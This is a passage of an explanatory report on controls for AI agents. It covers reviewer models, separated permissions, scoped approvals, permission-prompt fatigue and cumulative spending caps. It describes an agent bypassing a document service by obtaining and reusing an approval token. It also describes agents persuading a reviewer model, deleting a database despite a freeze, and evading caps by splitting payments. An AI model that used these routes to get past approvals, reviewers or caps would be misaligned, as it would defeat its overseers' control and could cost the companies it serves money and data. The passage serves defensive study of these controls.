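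Shared information can matter as much as shared training. Two models from rival developers will both approve a forged invoice if the invoice is all they see. Clark and Wilson's reason for the control suggests giving the reviewer evidence the first agent didn't supply, such as a delivery record from the warehouse or bank details that someone has confirmed by telephone.

### Dividing what agents can do

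Some repairs don't need the agents to have different judgement. They take away one agent's ability to complete the harmful action, whatever it decides.

Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity and a named human owner, instead of using shared secrets or reusing service accounts. For jobs that involve both gathering evidence and fixing problems, it recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing. It says deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges should require further approval at the time. It also tells companies to analyse combined permissions as well as those of each role.

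Microsoft's advice to separate read and write roles is sensible, but it comes without test results. It would have helped in the Replit and Kiro cases, where the damage came from a single destructive permission. It would do less for accounts payable, because adding a supplier and paying one are both writes, so one role could still do both. Two roles also provide no separation if the same agent can use both.

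Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, go further. L3M is a system for running agents, built at Amazon, that gives each agent unforgeable capabilities of the kind Hardy proposed. It separates writing a program from approving it and running it:

1. A writer edits the program but can't run it.
2. A gate, which may be a person, approves the exact contents and records their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
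3. An executor runs only a file that matches the hash. It can't alter the file, and it can write results only to a new folder.

For one kind of build file, only a human can approve it, and any later edit cancels the approval. For larger builds, L3M can divide the work between two agents: a builder that may write and compile the code but not run the result, and a runner that may run it but not change it. If an attacker takes over the builder with planted text, the builder can produce malicious code, but that code does nothing until somebody hands it to the runner, which has no network connection. Compiling can also execute code, so the builder needs a secure sandbox too.

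The same approach can separate reading secrets from sending messages. Suppose a private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access, while a research agent can search the web but can't see the code. The private agent sends the researcher its questions, padded to a fixed total of *k* bytes. Let *S* be the source code, *M* the private agent's messages, *E* everything the researcher sends out, and *Z* the information that is already public. Then

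*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

The left-hand side is how much the researcher's output can reveal about the code, and the middle term is how much information the messages contain. The researcher can't pass on more than it received, so a 200-byte question can leak at most 1,600 bits, however many web searches follow. That is a small part of a large program, but enough to hold a 256-bit secret key. The limit fails if the agents can also signal in another way, such as through message timing. L3M does not yet enforce a budget for what the messages may reveal.

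These divisions still work when both agents run on the same model, which is their main advantage over a reviewer. They don't protect against whoever holds both halves of the authority. In L3M an agent can't give a child more authority than it has itself, so an agent that starts both the builder and the runner must already have the authority of both. The separation covers every agent only if a human grants the two halves separately. L3M doesn't require anyone to use these patterns. Eisenach and colleagues say it lets a human give one agent both the private source and unrestricted network access.

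The restrictions also lowered the agent's success rate. On 37 programming tasks, with three attempts at each, an L3M agent with a shell and no review solved 41.7% at least once. Without the shell, using only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, solved 59.5% with all its permission checks off, though part of its lead over L3M reflects L3M's lack of tuning.

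### A model as reviewer, and a person behind it

For riskier calls, L3M uses a second model, which has no tools, as a reviewer. The reviewer reads the proposed call and the agent's stated reason, and returns a verdict of "safe" or "wild", sometimes with a safer alternative. The agent can then go ahead with a safe call, switch to another method or withdraw. If it still proposes a wild call, it sends the reviewer a defence. If they still disagree, L3M refers the call to a human.

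By default the reviewer is a smaller model, but if nobody has configured one, it is the agent's own model. The experiments used Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, two models from the same developer. The reviewer's first verdict was "safe" for about two thirds of shell calls. After discussion, about 90% of calls ended as safe, the agent switched to a less risky tool for about 6%, and it withdrew 2%. Only 2.4% ended in a disagreement for a human to settle. Each review took a median of 8.6 seconds, and reviews added about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens per attempt but barely changed the success rate.

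This shows that review is affordable, but not that it catches harmful actions. Eisenach and colleagues don't report how many of the calls were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones the reviewer approved. When the agent defended a call that the reviewer had rejected, the reviewer reversed its decision about nine times in ten. Its first objections may have been mostly mistaken, or the agent may have been able to persuade it to approve almost any call.

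A more basic weakness is that L3M escalates to a person only when the two models disagree. If both models make the same mistake, they agree, and nobody is consulted. This kind of escalation therefore misses the errors for which a company most needs someone with different judgement.

A person should therefore approve the most serious irreversible steps, even when every model has approved them. A company must choose those steps by the harm they could do. L3M's test would miss some of them, because it skips review for any action whose reach a capability has already limited, even if nobody can undo the action. Under that test, a payment tool restricted to a list of known suppliers would need no review, whether it sent one payment or sixty.

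### What an agent reviewer is still worth

Even the flawed reviewer in the 1% example is useful, because it cuts the number of wrong payments from 100 to 50 out of 10,000. A company that would lose $9,500 on each error saves $475,000, minus the cost of some extra computing. The danger is that the company may expect only one bad payment to get through and remove other checks as a result.

A reviewer can also differ from the first agent in important ways even when they share a model. It can have different instructions and no deadline. If it never sees the supplier's email, text hidden there can't reach it directly. It doesn't get bored checking hundreds of invoices. It can also catch plain violations reliably, even if it misses subtle ones. Every judge that Pandey and colleagues tested, for example, blocked the disclosure to an outsider.

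A model from a different developer is probably a better reviewer than another copy of the same model, since it removes at least one source of shared error. But it should not count as one of the *k* users for a task that could ruin the company. For such tasks, an agent reviewer works better when it screens the work before the second person reviews it than when it replaces that person.

The accounts-payable company could apply this without rehiring all its clerks. To avoid authority replication, one agent would enter invoices, and another, with its own identity, would pay them but could not add suppliers or edit bank details. A model from another developer could compare each invoice with the warehouse's delivery record. A person would phone each new supplier to confirm its bank details before the first payment. The call might take ten minutes. It would have stopped all sixty payments, and neither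 agent could have made up the supplier's answer.

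## What an approval covers and how it is tied to an action

When a manager clicks "approve" on a payment, she has a particular payment in mind, but the software may record only that she clicked. If the record leaves out the amount, the bank account or how many times the payment may go through, an agent can later use her approval for something she never considered.

Suppose the accounts-payable company starts requiring a manager's approval for every payment to a new supplier. The agent asks to pay a $9,500 invoice for packaging, and the manager approves. Her approval must specify eight things to cover only that payment.

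| The approval specifies | In this case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The accounts-payable agent | Another agent finds the approval and uses it |
| Approver | A manager with authority over new suppliers | The agent names somebody who had no power to approve the payment |
| Action | Pay $9,500 | The agent pays a larger sum, or uses the approval to edit bank details |
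| Resource | One numbered invoice | The agent pays a different invoice |
| Recipient | One verified bank account | The money goes to another account |
| Purpose | Packaging that the warehouse has received | The agent pays for goods that never arrived |
| Expiry | Friday at 5 pm | The agent pays months later, after the company has disputed the bill |
| Number of uses | One | The agent pays the same invoice sixty times |

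If the approval doesn't limit how many times it can be used, the agent could send $9,500 to the right account, for the right invoice, sixty times before Friday, a total of $570,000.

A payment request often identifies the recipient by a supplier number, while the bank details are kept in a separate record. If the approval covers "supplier 88" and the agent is permitted to edit supplier 88's details, the agent can direct the payment to a different account and still match the approval. The approval should therefore specify the bank account, or lapse when anyone changes the supplier's record.

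Purpose is the hardest item to enforce. Software can compare the agent's stated purpose with the approved one, but the agent can pass that check by repeating the approved words. It is safer to require evidence of the purpose, such as a delivery record that the agent can't create or edit.

An approval can also cover a range of actions. For an electricity bill, a manager might allow one payment a month of up to $2,000 to one account until the end of the year. She then doesn't have to approve every bill, which matters because people who get too many requests tend to stop reading them. She still has to choose the range herself rather than leave it to whatever the software allows.

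### When holding a token is enough

Systems often represent an approval as a token, which the agent obtains from one service and presents to another. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (Shi and Mou, 2026) describes what happens when the second service checks little more than whether the agent has a token.

They were contestants in the OpenClaw Agent Security Attack Competition, where teams try to make an agent misuse simulated tools. Their three targets were in an imaginary company's document system. The agent had to read a top-secret document belonging to the chief executive, send that document to a compliance address, and read a confidential personnel plan. The instructions presented each task as routine office work, and the agent typically proceeded as follows:

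1. It asked the document service for the document. The service refused, but its reply mentioned a field called *authorized_by*.
2. It asked the approval service for access, naming a user as the approver, and received a token.
3. It put the token in the *authorized_by* field and tried again, and the document service complied.

The token recorded an approver and a broad type of resource. But the logs contain no check that the approver had authority over the particular document, or that the approval covered the particular action, recipient and purpose. Shi and Mou say the document service should have checked six things together: requester, approver, resource, action, recipient and purpose. They also recommend an expiry.

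To see how repeatable this was, they ran 23 more experiments on their own copy of the contest environment. In nine runs with the original instructions, the agent always obtained and used a token, and it completed the task eight times. In the other run, it used the token to open the document but then looked up the access log instead of exporting the file. Another 12 runs each left out one part of the instructions, and all 12 succeeded. Three of them left out the advice to request a token, so the refusal message was probably enough to make the agent look for one. Two tests outside the document system did not follow the pattern.

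The sample is small and comes from a simulated office, with tasks chosen to try to break the system, so it doesn't show how many real approval systems have the same flaw. Shi and Mou also didn't test their proposed defences. One of these, asking the agent to consider whether its token covers the request, would be weak as the main control because an attacker may already have misled the agent. Checking the details in the document service is more promising, since the service can refuse the request even if the agent has been misled.

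Shi and Mou also suggest testing with pairs of tasks that look alike but differ in one relevant detail, such as whether a document goes to a colleague or an outsider. The accounts-payable company could test its own system this way. It would approve one test payment, then try to use the approval eight times, changing one row of the table each time. If an attempt succeeds, the approval doesn't control the detail that was changed.

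### Telling the model to ask first

The simplest approval rule is an instruction telling the agent to get permission before doing anything dangerous. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. The models judged 150 proposed computer operations, five times each. By Jing's count, they permitted the operation in 349 of the 447 usable answers about dangerous operations (78.1%).

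The 78.1% figure shows how often the models would fail to stop a dangerous operation if nobody else was going to, not how often they would run one without asking. Jing's scoring counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that nobody is there to answer and the agent will approve its own request. But the instruction required the models to ask for confirmation, so a model that followed it perfectly would have scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra did score 100% on the dangerous operations. It never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls, including those about harmless operations.

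The models' inconsistency is better evidence against relying on an instruction. Jing used the setting that minimises randomness, yet repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time. The models also asked for confirmation when they didn't need to. For ordinary operations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked 62.7% of the time and Claude Opus 5 asked 28.0% of the time. A manager would have trouble predicting which payments such an agent would ask her to confirm. In the Replit case, the code freeze seems to have been an instruction of this kind, and the agent deleted the database anyway.

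### Four roles between the agent and the computer

Jing's alternative puts separate software between the agent and the operating system. It has four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate applies fixed rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means a person must approve the action, and no answer within a set time counts as a refusal. "Deny" blocks the action unless somebody explicitly overrides it.
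- The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

Jing assumes that the agent is the attacker, either because somebody has planted instructions in its input or because it is pursuing a harmful goal. It therefore keeps the gate, its rules and the log where the agent can't change them. The agent can submit an ordinary text command or a structured request. A structured request gives the type of operation from a fixed list, the full location of each file and any other details. It is easier to judge because the gate doesn't have to interpret the many ways of writing the same command.

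An approval applies only to the exact bytes that will run, and only once. When the gate assesses a file, it records the file's hash, the same kind of fingerprint that L3M uses. Before the file runs, the gate and the executor each compute the hash again, and any change to the file cancels the approval. The executor itself then records that the agent has used the approval, because if another component had that job and failed, the approval would remain valid.

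Jing added both protections after tests showed they were needed. The first version hashed the description of the action but not the file, so an agent could get an approval, replace the file and run something else. Jing tried seven variations of this attack from start to finish, and two of them deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, which rose to 100% once each approval worked only once.

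For the accounts-payable agent, the exact bytes could be a payment instruction containing the bank account, the amount and the invoice number. If the agent changed one digit after the manager approved it, the payment would not go through. But an instruction that said only "pay supplier 88" would still match the approved bytes after somebody edited the supplier's bank details. A script that downloads its next commands from a website has a similar weakness. The company has to put everything that determines the result in the approved file, or lock whatever the file refers to.

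An exact match also doesn't mean the manager understood what she approved. If the agent shows her a friendly summary and a 300-line script, the hash guarantees only that the script she was shown is the one that runs. She needs a description generated by trusted software from the script or payment instruction, because the agent's own summary could be misleading.

### What Jing's benchmark measured

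Jing tested the system on 313 cases: 54 ordinary operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the checks, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals or the files they covered, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. The attack-success figures below cover the 117 bypass attempts that could have run on the test computer. The row for all four roles already includes single-use approvals.

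| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with the file's hash checked before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox restricts which files a program can change, regardless of the gate's decision. It accounts for the final drop in successful attacks, from 30.8% to 7.7%, and Jing warns against crediting the four roles with the whole improvement. The last two rows are the most informative about cause because each adds only one protection to the row above it, while the earlier rows change several things at once.

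Checking the file's hash made no difference to these attacks because it guards against tampering. In the 31 tampering cases, it raised the number blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%). This increase is the relevant evidence for tying an approval to exact bytes, not the fall from 98.3% to 7.7%.

The 7.7% also comes partly from a simulation, because Jing predicted how the sandbox would respond instead of running every attack against it. A later test on the real sandbox produced 66 usable results, and five attacks took effect (7.6%). The close match is mostly luck, because the simulation had also predicted that five of these attacks would take effect, but a different five. One of the real attacks deleted a decoy file outside the folder the agent was supposed to stay in.

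A further experiment gives firmer evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran the same 88 attacks with the sandbox on and with it off. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that succeeded when it was off, and no attack succeeded only with it on.

The complete system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks. Jing first counted 11 refusals, but five were errors in the simulation, which had treated reading a file as changing it. The gate refused none of the 54. The six refusals came from the sandbox, which had a different list of permitted folders and blocked work the gate had approved. Matching the two lists should remove some of these refusals, though the company would have to decide which list was right.

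Jing also reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0% for the complete system, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. The scoring counts "ask" as permission here too, so in some of these cases the gate may have asked for a person's approval. The system might do better than its scores suggest if a careful person answered, but not if the person approved everything. Jing didn't test how people respond when an agent asks them for wider access.

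The gate uses no language model, so its decisions cost almost nothing, whereas the hosted models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The log lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. These losses could undermine single-use approvals, because an approval looks unused if the record of its use is missing. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses in Jing's tests, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Searching a log of 50,000 lines for a recent approval took 164 milliseconds at first, and less than one millisecond after Jing changed the search to start from the newest entry. In the tests with deliberate faults, the system refused to act 87.5% of the time, so some faults still let actions through.

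Jing, an independent researcher, is the preprint's only author and built both the system and its benchmark. All the tests ran on one Windows computer and left out agents that collude. But Jing finalised the benchmark before evaluating any version of the system, and released the results for each case so that others can check them. The measurements cover only individual operations. If the accounts-payable agent obtained sixty valid approvals, each for a different $9,500 invoice, every hash would match and no approval would be used twice, even if the manager had never seen the total.

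### What permission means in law

American courts have had to decide whether permission to use a computer covers every use of it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and exceeding authorised access. In 2021, the Supreme Court considered the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. His department allowed such searches only for law enforcement, according to the opinion in *Van Buren v. United States* (Leagle).

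The Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that someone allowed to obtain information for certain purposes does not break this law by obtaining it for another. *The CFAA “Gates-Up-or-Down” Metaphor Is Baffling Courts*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the majority calling this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular part of it. The post's title suggests that lower courts have struggled to apply the metaphor. The Court left open whether only a technical barrier can close a gate, or whether a contract or written policy can too.

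Van Buren's search was formally authorised but not approved. His department could still discipline him for it, and other laws might apply, but under the decision this statute does not punish someone for using authorised access in an unapproved way. An owner who grants access has not necessarily agreed to everything that access allows.

The first federal appeals ruling to apply the same law to an AI agent was mainly about who had accessed the site. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* reports that in March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon, on the principle that a website's owner can refuse access to a third party even if the user consents.

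The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court based its decision on the technical design. The user's own browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions for the assistant. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place in September.

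The ruling is narrow because it found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the facts so far, and a differently built agent might get a different result. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that a judge has since trimmed Amazon's amended claims but let those about iPhones and iPads proceed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, quotes the court as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. It adds that the court treated the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Even if it was the user who accessed Amazon, the user may not have agreed to everything the assistant did there.

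Agency law, the law about people who act for others, addresses that question more directly. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. The test takes account of purpose and context, so it can fill gaps in an approval that a gate would leave open. Since the Ninth Circuit treated the assistant as a tool, agency law is at most an analogy for AI agents, but a useful one for deciding what somebody approved.

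In one version of the sixty payments, a manager tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and the agent splits a genuine bill for $570,000 into instalments of $9,500. The payment controls allow each instalment. A human clerk given the same instruction could reasonably believe that the manager wanted the ordinary bills paid without further questions. But a clerk who had just been refused the full payment and knew that larger sums needed a manager's approval could hardly claim to believe that the manager wanted the limit avoided.

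## Speed, volume and cumulative limits

An agent that starts paying the wrong supplier could make one payment every ten seconds, or 360 in an hour. At $9,500 each, that is $3.42 million. The loss before anyone steps in is roughly

payments per hour × amount of each payment × hours until someone stops them.

Giving a clerk's job to an agent can multiply the first number by a hundred without shortening the last. The obvious response is to have people check more of what the agent does.

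### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a company's agents perform 5,000 operations an hour. Its rules refer 1% of them to a person, who spends three minutes on each. The number of reviewers it needs is

5,000 × 0.01 × 3 / 60 = 2.5,

all working without a break. If the agents run day and night, that is 60 hours of reviewing a day, or seven and a half eight-hour shifts. Even this is a minimum, because referrals come in bursts and a team with no spare time never works off the backlog.

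Few companies have published how fast their agents work. Okta, which sells identity software, argues that human approval becomes unworkable at 5,000 operations a minute, sixty times the speed assumed here. But it derived that figure from the request limits of companies that host language models, without measuring any agents. Okta also assumes that only 5 operations in 10,000 need review. At three minutes each, those reviews would require 7.5 reviewers, which is expensive but possible. The number of reviewers needed depends as much on the share of operations referred as on the speed.

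The same calculation limits how fast agents can work. One reviewer can handle 20 referrals an hour, so if 1% of operations need review, she can support 2,000 operations an hour. A company with one reviewer and faster agents has to slow the agents down, refer fewer operations, or accept that she will stop reading the referrals.

### What people do with permission prompts

Some evidence suggests that a reviewer will stop reading the commands she approves. Claude Code users long had to approve commands one at a time, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them.

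The later post describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer handling 20 referrals an hour would reach her fiftieth in two and a half hours.

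The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so the 13.6% may be too pessimistic for an accountant guarding her employer's money. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may already have been faster to click through them.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

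The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Some probably just want the work done differently, but they are evidently reading the plans. This suggests that agents should ask for approval less often and for larger units of work. A manager who sees "60 payments to one new supplier, total $570,000" is much more likely to object than one who sees only payment 37.

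Anthropic's solution is to have a second model review the commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance did not decline over a session. In earlier tests on real use inside Anthropic, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 cases where an agent had overreached. At 5,000 operations an hour, a 0.4% error rate means about 20 mistaken blocks an hour. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action.

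These are a company's tests of its own product, published to justify changing the default, but they are still good evidence that a model reviews routine commands better than a tired person does. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The sixty payments, though, require a control that adds them up rather than better judgement about each one.

### Limits on many actions together

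Lowering the threshold on individual payments would not help much. If the accounts-payable company sent every payment of $1,000 or more to a manager, the agent could split the $570,000 into 571 payments of just under $1,000. At one every ten seconds, this would take about an hour and a half. The manager would also have to approve every ordinary bill of $1,000 or more, and would probably read them less carefully.

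A cumulative limit caps the total effect of many actions. In the formulas below, *a* is the amount the agent wants to pay, *S* is a total already paid, and *C* is the cap on that total. The last column shows the result of applying each limit on its own to the sixty payments of $9,500.

| Limit | Allow the payment only if | Example | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | *n* + 1 ≤ *r*, where *n* is the number of payments in the past hour | *r* = 10 | All 60, in just over five hours |
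| Moving window | *S* + *a* ≤ *C*, where *S* covers the past 24 hours | *C* = $100,000 | 10 in the first 24 hours ($95,000) |
| Per recipient | *S*ₚ + *a* ≤ *C*ₚ, where *S*ₚ is the total paid to bank account *p* in the past 30 days | *C*ₚ = $10,000 | 1 in the first 30 days ($9,500) |
| Per task | *S*ₖ + *a* ≤ *C*ₖ, where *S*ₖ is the total paid for task *k* | *C*ₖ = $40,000 | 4 ($38,000) |
| Per owner | *S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₘ + *a* ≤ *C*, where each *S* is one agent's total for the past 24 hours | *C* = $100,000 | 10 in the first 24 hours, however many agents share the work |

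A rate limit doesn't restrict the total for long, but it gives people time to notice a problem, such as sixty payments over five hours to a supplier nobody recognises.

The cap should apply to a rolling 24-hour window. If a $100,000 cap resets at midnight instead, the agent can send $95,000 at 11:55 pm and another $95,000 at 12:05 am. A rolling window prevents this, but the agent can still make new payments as old ones drop out of the window, so it could send ten payments a day and finish on the sixth day. A second cap over a month or a quarter limits the total.

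The cap per recipient is the tightest of the five here but also the easiest to evade, because an agent that can add suppliers can invent sixty of them and pay each one once. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total paid to new suppliers whose details nobody has confirmed. An agent that chooses its own task labels can evade a task cap in a similar way, by putting each payment under a new task, so the label has to come from the manager's approval.

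A spending cap on each agent limits the total only if the company also controls the number of agents. Ten agents with caps of $100,000 each can spend $1 million, and an agent that can start others can raise that total. The owner's cap has to cover the combined spending of all the agents, including any that they start.

These limits work best when each payment must pass all of them, but they also block legitimate work. *APEX* (2026) tested spending rules on agents that pay for online services. The rules cut total spending from $550 to $400, but only 52.8% of legitimate requests succeeded. An attacker who controls one agent can also spend a shared cap's entire allowance on worthless purchases, leaving the other agents unable to pay bills such as electricity.

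### Ten agents and one balance

A correct formula can still fail if several agents use it at once. Suppose ten purchasing agents share a cap of $100,000, of which they have already spent $80,000. All ten check the balance at the same moment, and each finds $20,000 left. Each then spends $15,000, which is within the limit as far as its own check could tell. The total is

$80,000 + 10 × $15,000 = $230,000.

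If each had spent the full $20,000, the total would have been $280,000. The fault is the delay between checking the balance and recording the payment. Agents can lengthen this delay, because an agent may check the balance, spend a minute working out what to buy, and then pay.

The remedy is to reserve the money before paying. Let *R* be the total that agents have reserved but not yet paid. The system allows a payment only if

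*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *C*,

and it adds *a* to *R* in the same indivisible step, before it handles any other request. The ten agents now get a different result:

1. The first agent asks for $15,000. The total would be $80,000 + $0 + $15,000 = $95,000, so the system reserves the money.
2. The second agent asks for $15,000. The total would now be $80,000 + $15,000 + $15,000 = $110,000, so the system refuses. It refuses the other eight for the same reason.
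3. When the bank confirms the first payment, the system moves $15,000 from *R* to *S*. If the bank confirms that the payment failed, the system subtracts it from *R* and another agent can use the money.

Online businesses routinely use temporary holds. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) gives the examples of airlines and hotels, which hold a seat or a room until a deadline and then either confirm the booking or release it. An airline can safely release a seat at the deadline, but releasing money after ten minutes could let the agents spend it twice if a payment request is still on its way to the bank.

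### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

Sometimes a bank makes a payment but its reply gets lost. If the system assumes the payment failed and lets the agent try again, the supplier may get paid twice on one approval. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) presents a system built to prevent this.

AID-Guard starts with an exact action that a user has approved, such as one email to one recipient with one attachment. It reserves one use of the approval and issues a permission that works once. Just before the action goes out, it checks again that the request hasn't changed. If the reply gets lost, the use stays reserved. AID-Guard releases it, or transfers it to a single replacement attempt, only when the service provider confirms that the action didn't happen and that the original request will be rejected if it arrives late. Each reservation can therefore lead to at most one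 action.

The system behaved as its designers had predicted in all 210 trials with the test version of Stripe, a payment processor. In 30 more trials, Tong and colleagues confirmed and cancelled a payment at the same time, and no duplicate payment resulted. But the cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials didn't show what happens when the confirmation does. The tests of simultaneous requests inside AID-Guard overlapped only two operations at a time, far fewer than if ten agents drew on one balance at once. AID-Guard's quota also counts uses, so a company would have to add a running total in dollars.

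In its strictest form, AID-Guard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 35.4–43.8 percentage points, because they often needed an action that nobody had approved exactly. Under a looser version that allowed three uses of a type of action, agents completed 9–10 more ordinary tasks than under a version that allowed one exact action, with no unsafe results in 864 runs.

AID-Guard is a research prototype, and its guarantee covers only declared routes to an action. If an agent can also reach the bank through a forgotten connection, the reservation does not limit payments made that way. The guarantee also depends on providers that can recognise repeated requests and permanently cancel a request. With other providers, a payment whose outcome is uncertain still counts against the quota, which is safe but could eventually block legitimate work.

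### A precedent from automated trading

Stockbrokers faced the same problem well before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US stock trading, lost the company more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, described what happened in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

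Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function in the program had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 and moved the counter elsewhere in 2005, without testing whether the old function still worked. In 2012, Knight wrote new software that reused the old function's on-switch, and a technician forgot to install the new software on one of eight servers.

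On that server, 212 customer orders triggered the old function. The function had no running count, so it kept sending orders that the customers no longer needed. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the program sending the orders.

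Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened. The screen showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new software from the other seven servers, which set off the old function there too.

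This was an ordinary software fault and involved no AI. But the program had valid market access and sent the kind of orders it was meant to send, and nobody at Knight had approved their total.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, was already in force against this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. Brokers must also block erroneous orders, judged one at a time or over a short period. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

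Several of the rule's details carry over to agents. The SEC requires brokers to count each order when they enter it. One firm asked to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because exposure builds up too quickly. Counting orders at entry is the same idea as reserving money before paying. Brokers may count an order at less than its full value if their records show that such orders rarely lead to trades. Payments shouldn't get that discount, since nearly all go through.

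The SEC also allows a simpler way to divide a limit. A broker with a $1 million limit for a customer on five exchanges can set a fixed limit of $200,000 on each, provided it never moves one exchange's unused share to another. This avoids the concurrency fault without any communication between the exchanges. If the ten purchasing agents split their remaining $20,000 equally in this way, each could spend $2,000, and none could pay a $15,000 bill.

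Brokers must keep direct and exclusive control of their financial limits, so a customer can't raise its own limit. An agent shouldn't be able to raise its own limit either. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that brokers using several control systems must coordinate them, and should be ready to explain why they chose each threshold.

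The rule's effect is harder to judge. Knight's loss shows what a missing cap can cost, but these documents don't estimate how many losses working caps have prevented. Firms also don't always comply. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists failings that FINRA's examiners have found. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels, some had no procedure to ensure that temporary increases expired, and some relied on separate controls without considering the total. A company that sets caps for its agents will probably make the same mistakes.

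### Spending mandates

Payment companies are now writing caps into the instructions that users give their agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. In the AP2 specification's autonomous mode, the user signs an open mandate containing the constraints, and the agent then completes a closed mandate for each purchase. According to the vendor Eco, an open payment mandate can set a budget, a range of amounts, allowed recipients, dates, and how often the agent may pay.

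A mandate can therefore express most of the limits in the table, but somebody still has to keep the running totals. A shop that receives a closed mandate for $9,500 can check the signature, the recipient and the amount, but it can't tell from the document alone whether the agent has already spent the budget at fifty other shops. Farigate, which makes a product that checks mandates, acknowledges this in *What your agent platform must present*. The product records budgets and limits on repeat payments, but enforcing them is still only planned.

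The company that issues the payment credential is the natural place to keep the running total, since *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes it as verifying each payment mandate before it issues a credential. If the user's budget covers cards from two such companies, they would have to share a total, or the concurrency fault would return. In *AgentBank*, Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026) instead put the agents' balances and spending limits into programs on a blockchain, which keeps the total in one place.

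Another risk is that someone could reuse an old mandate. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* cites research showing that AP2 systems can be vulnerable to this unless each mandate is tied to the circumstances that produced it. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AP2 does include safeguards against overlapping uses of a mandate.

### Harm that a cap misses

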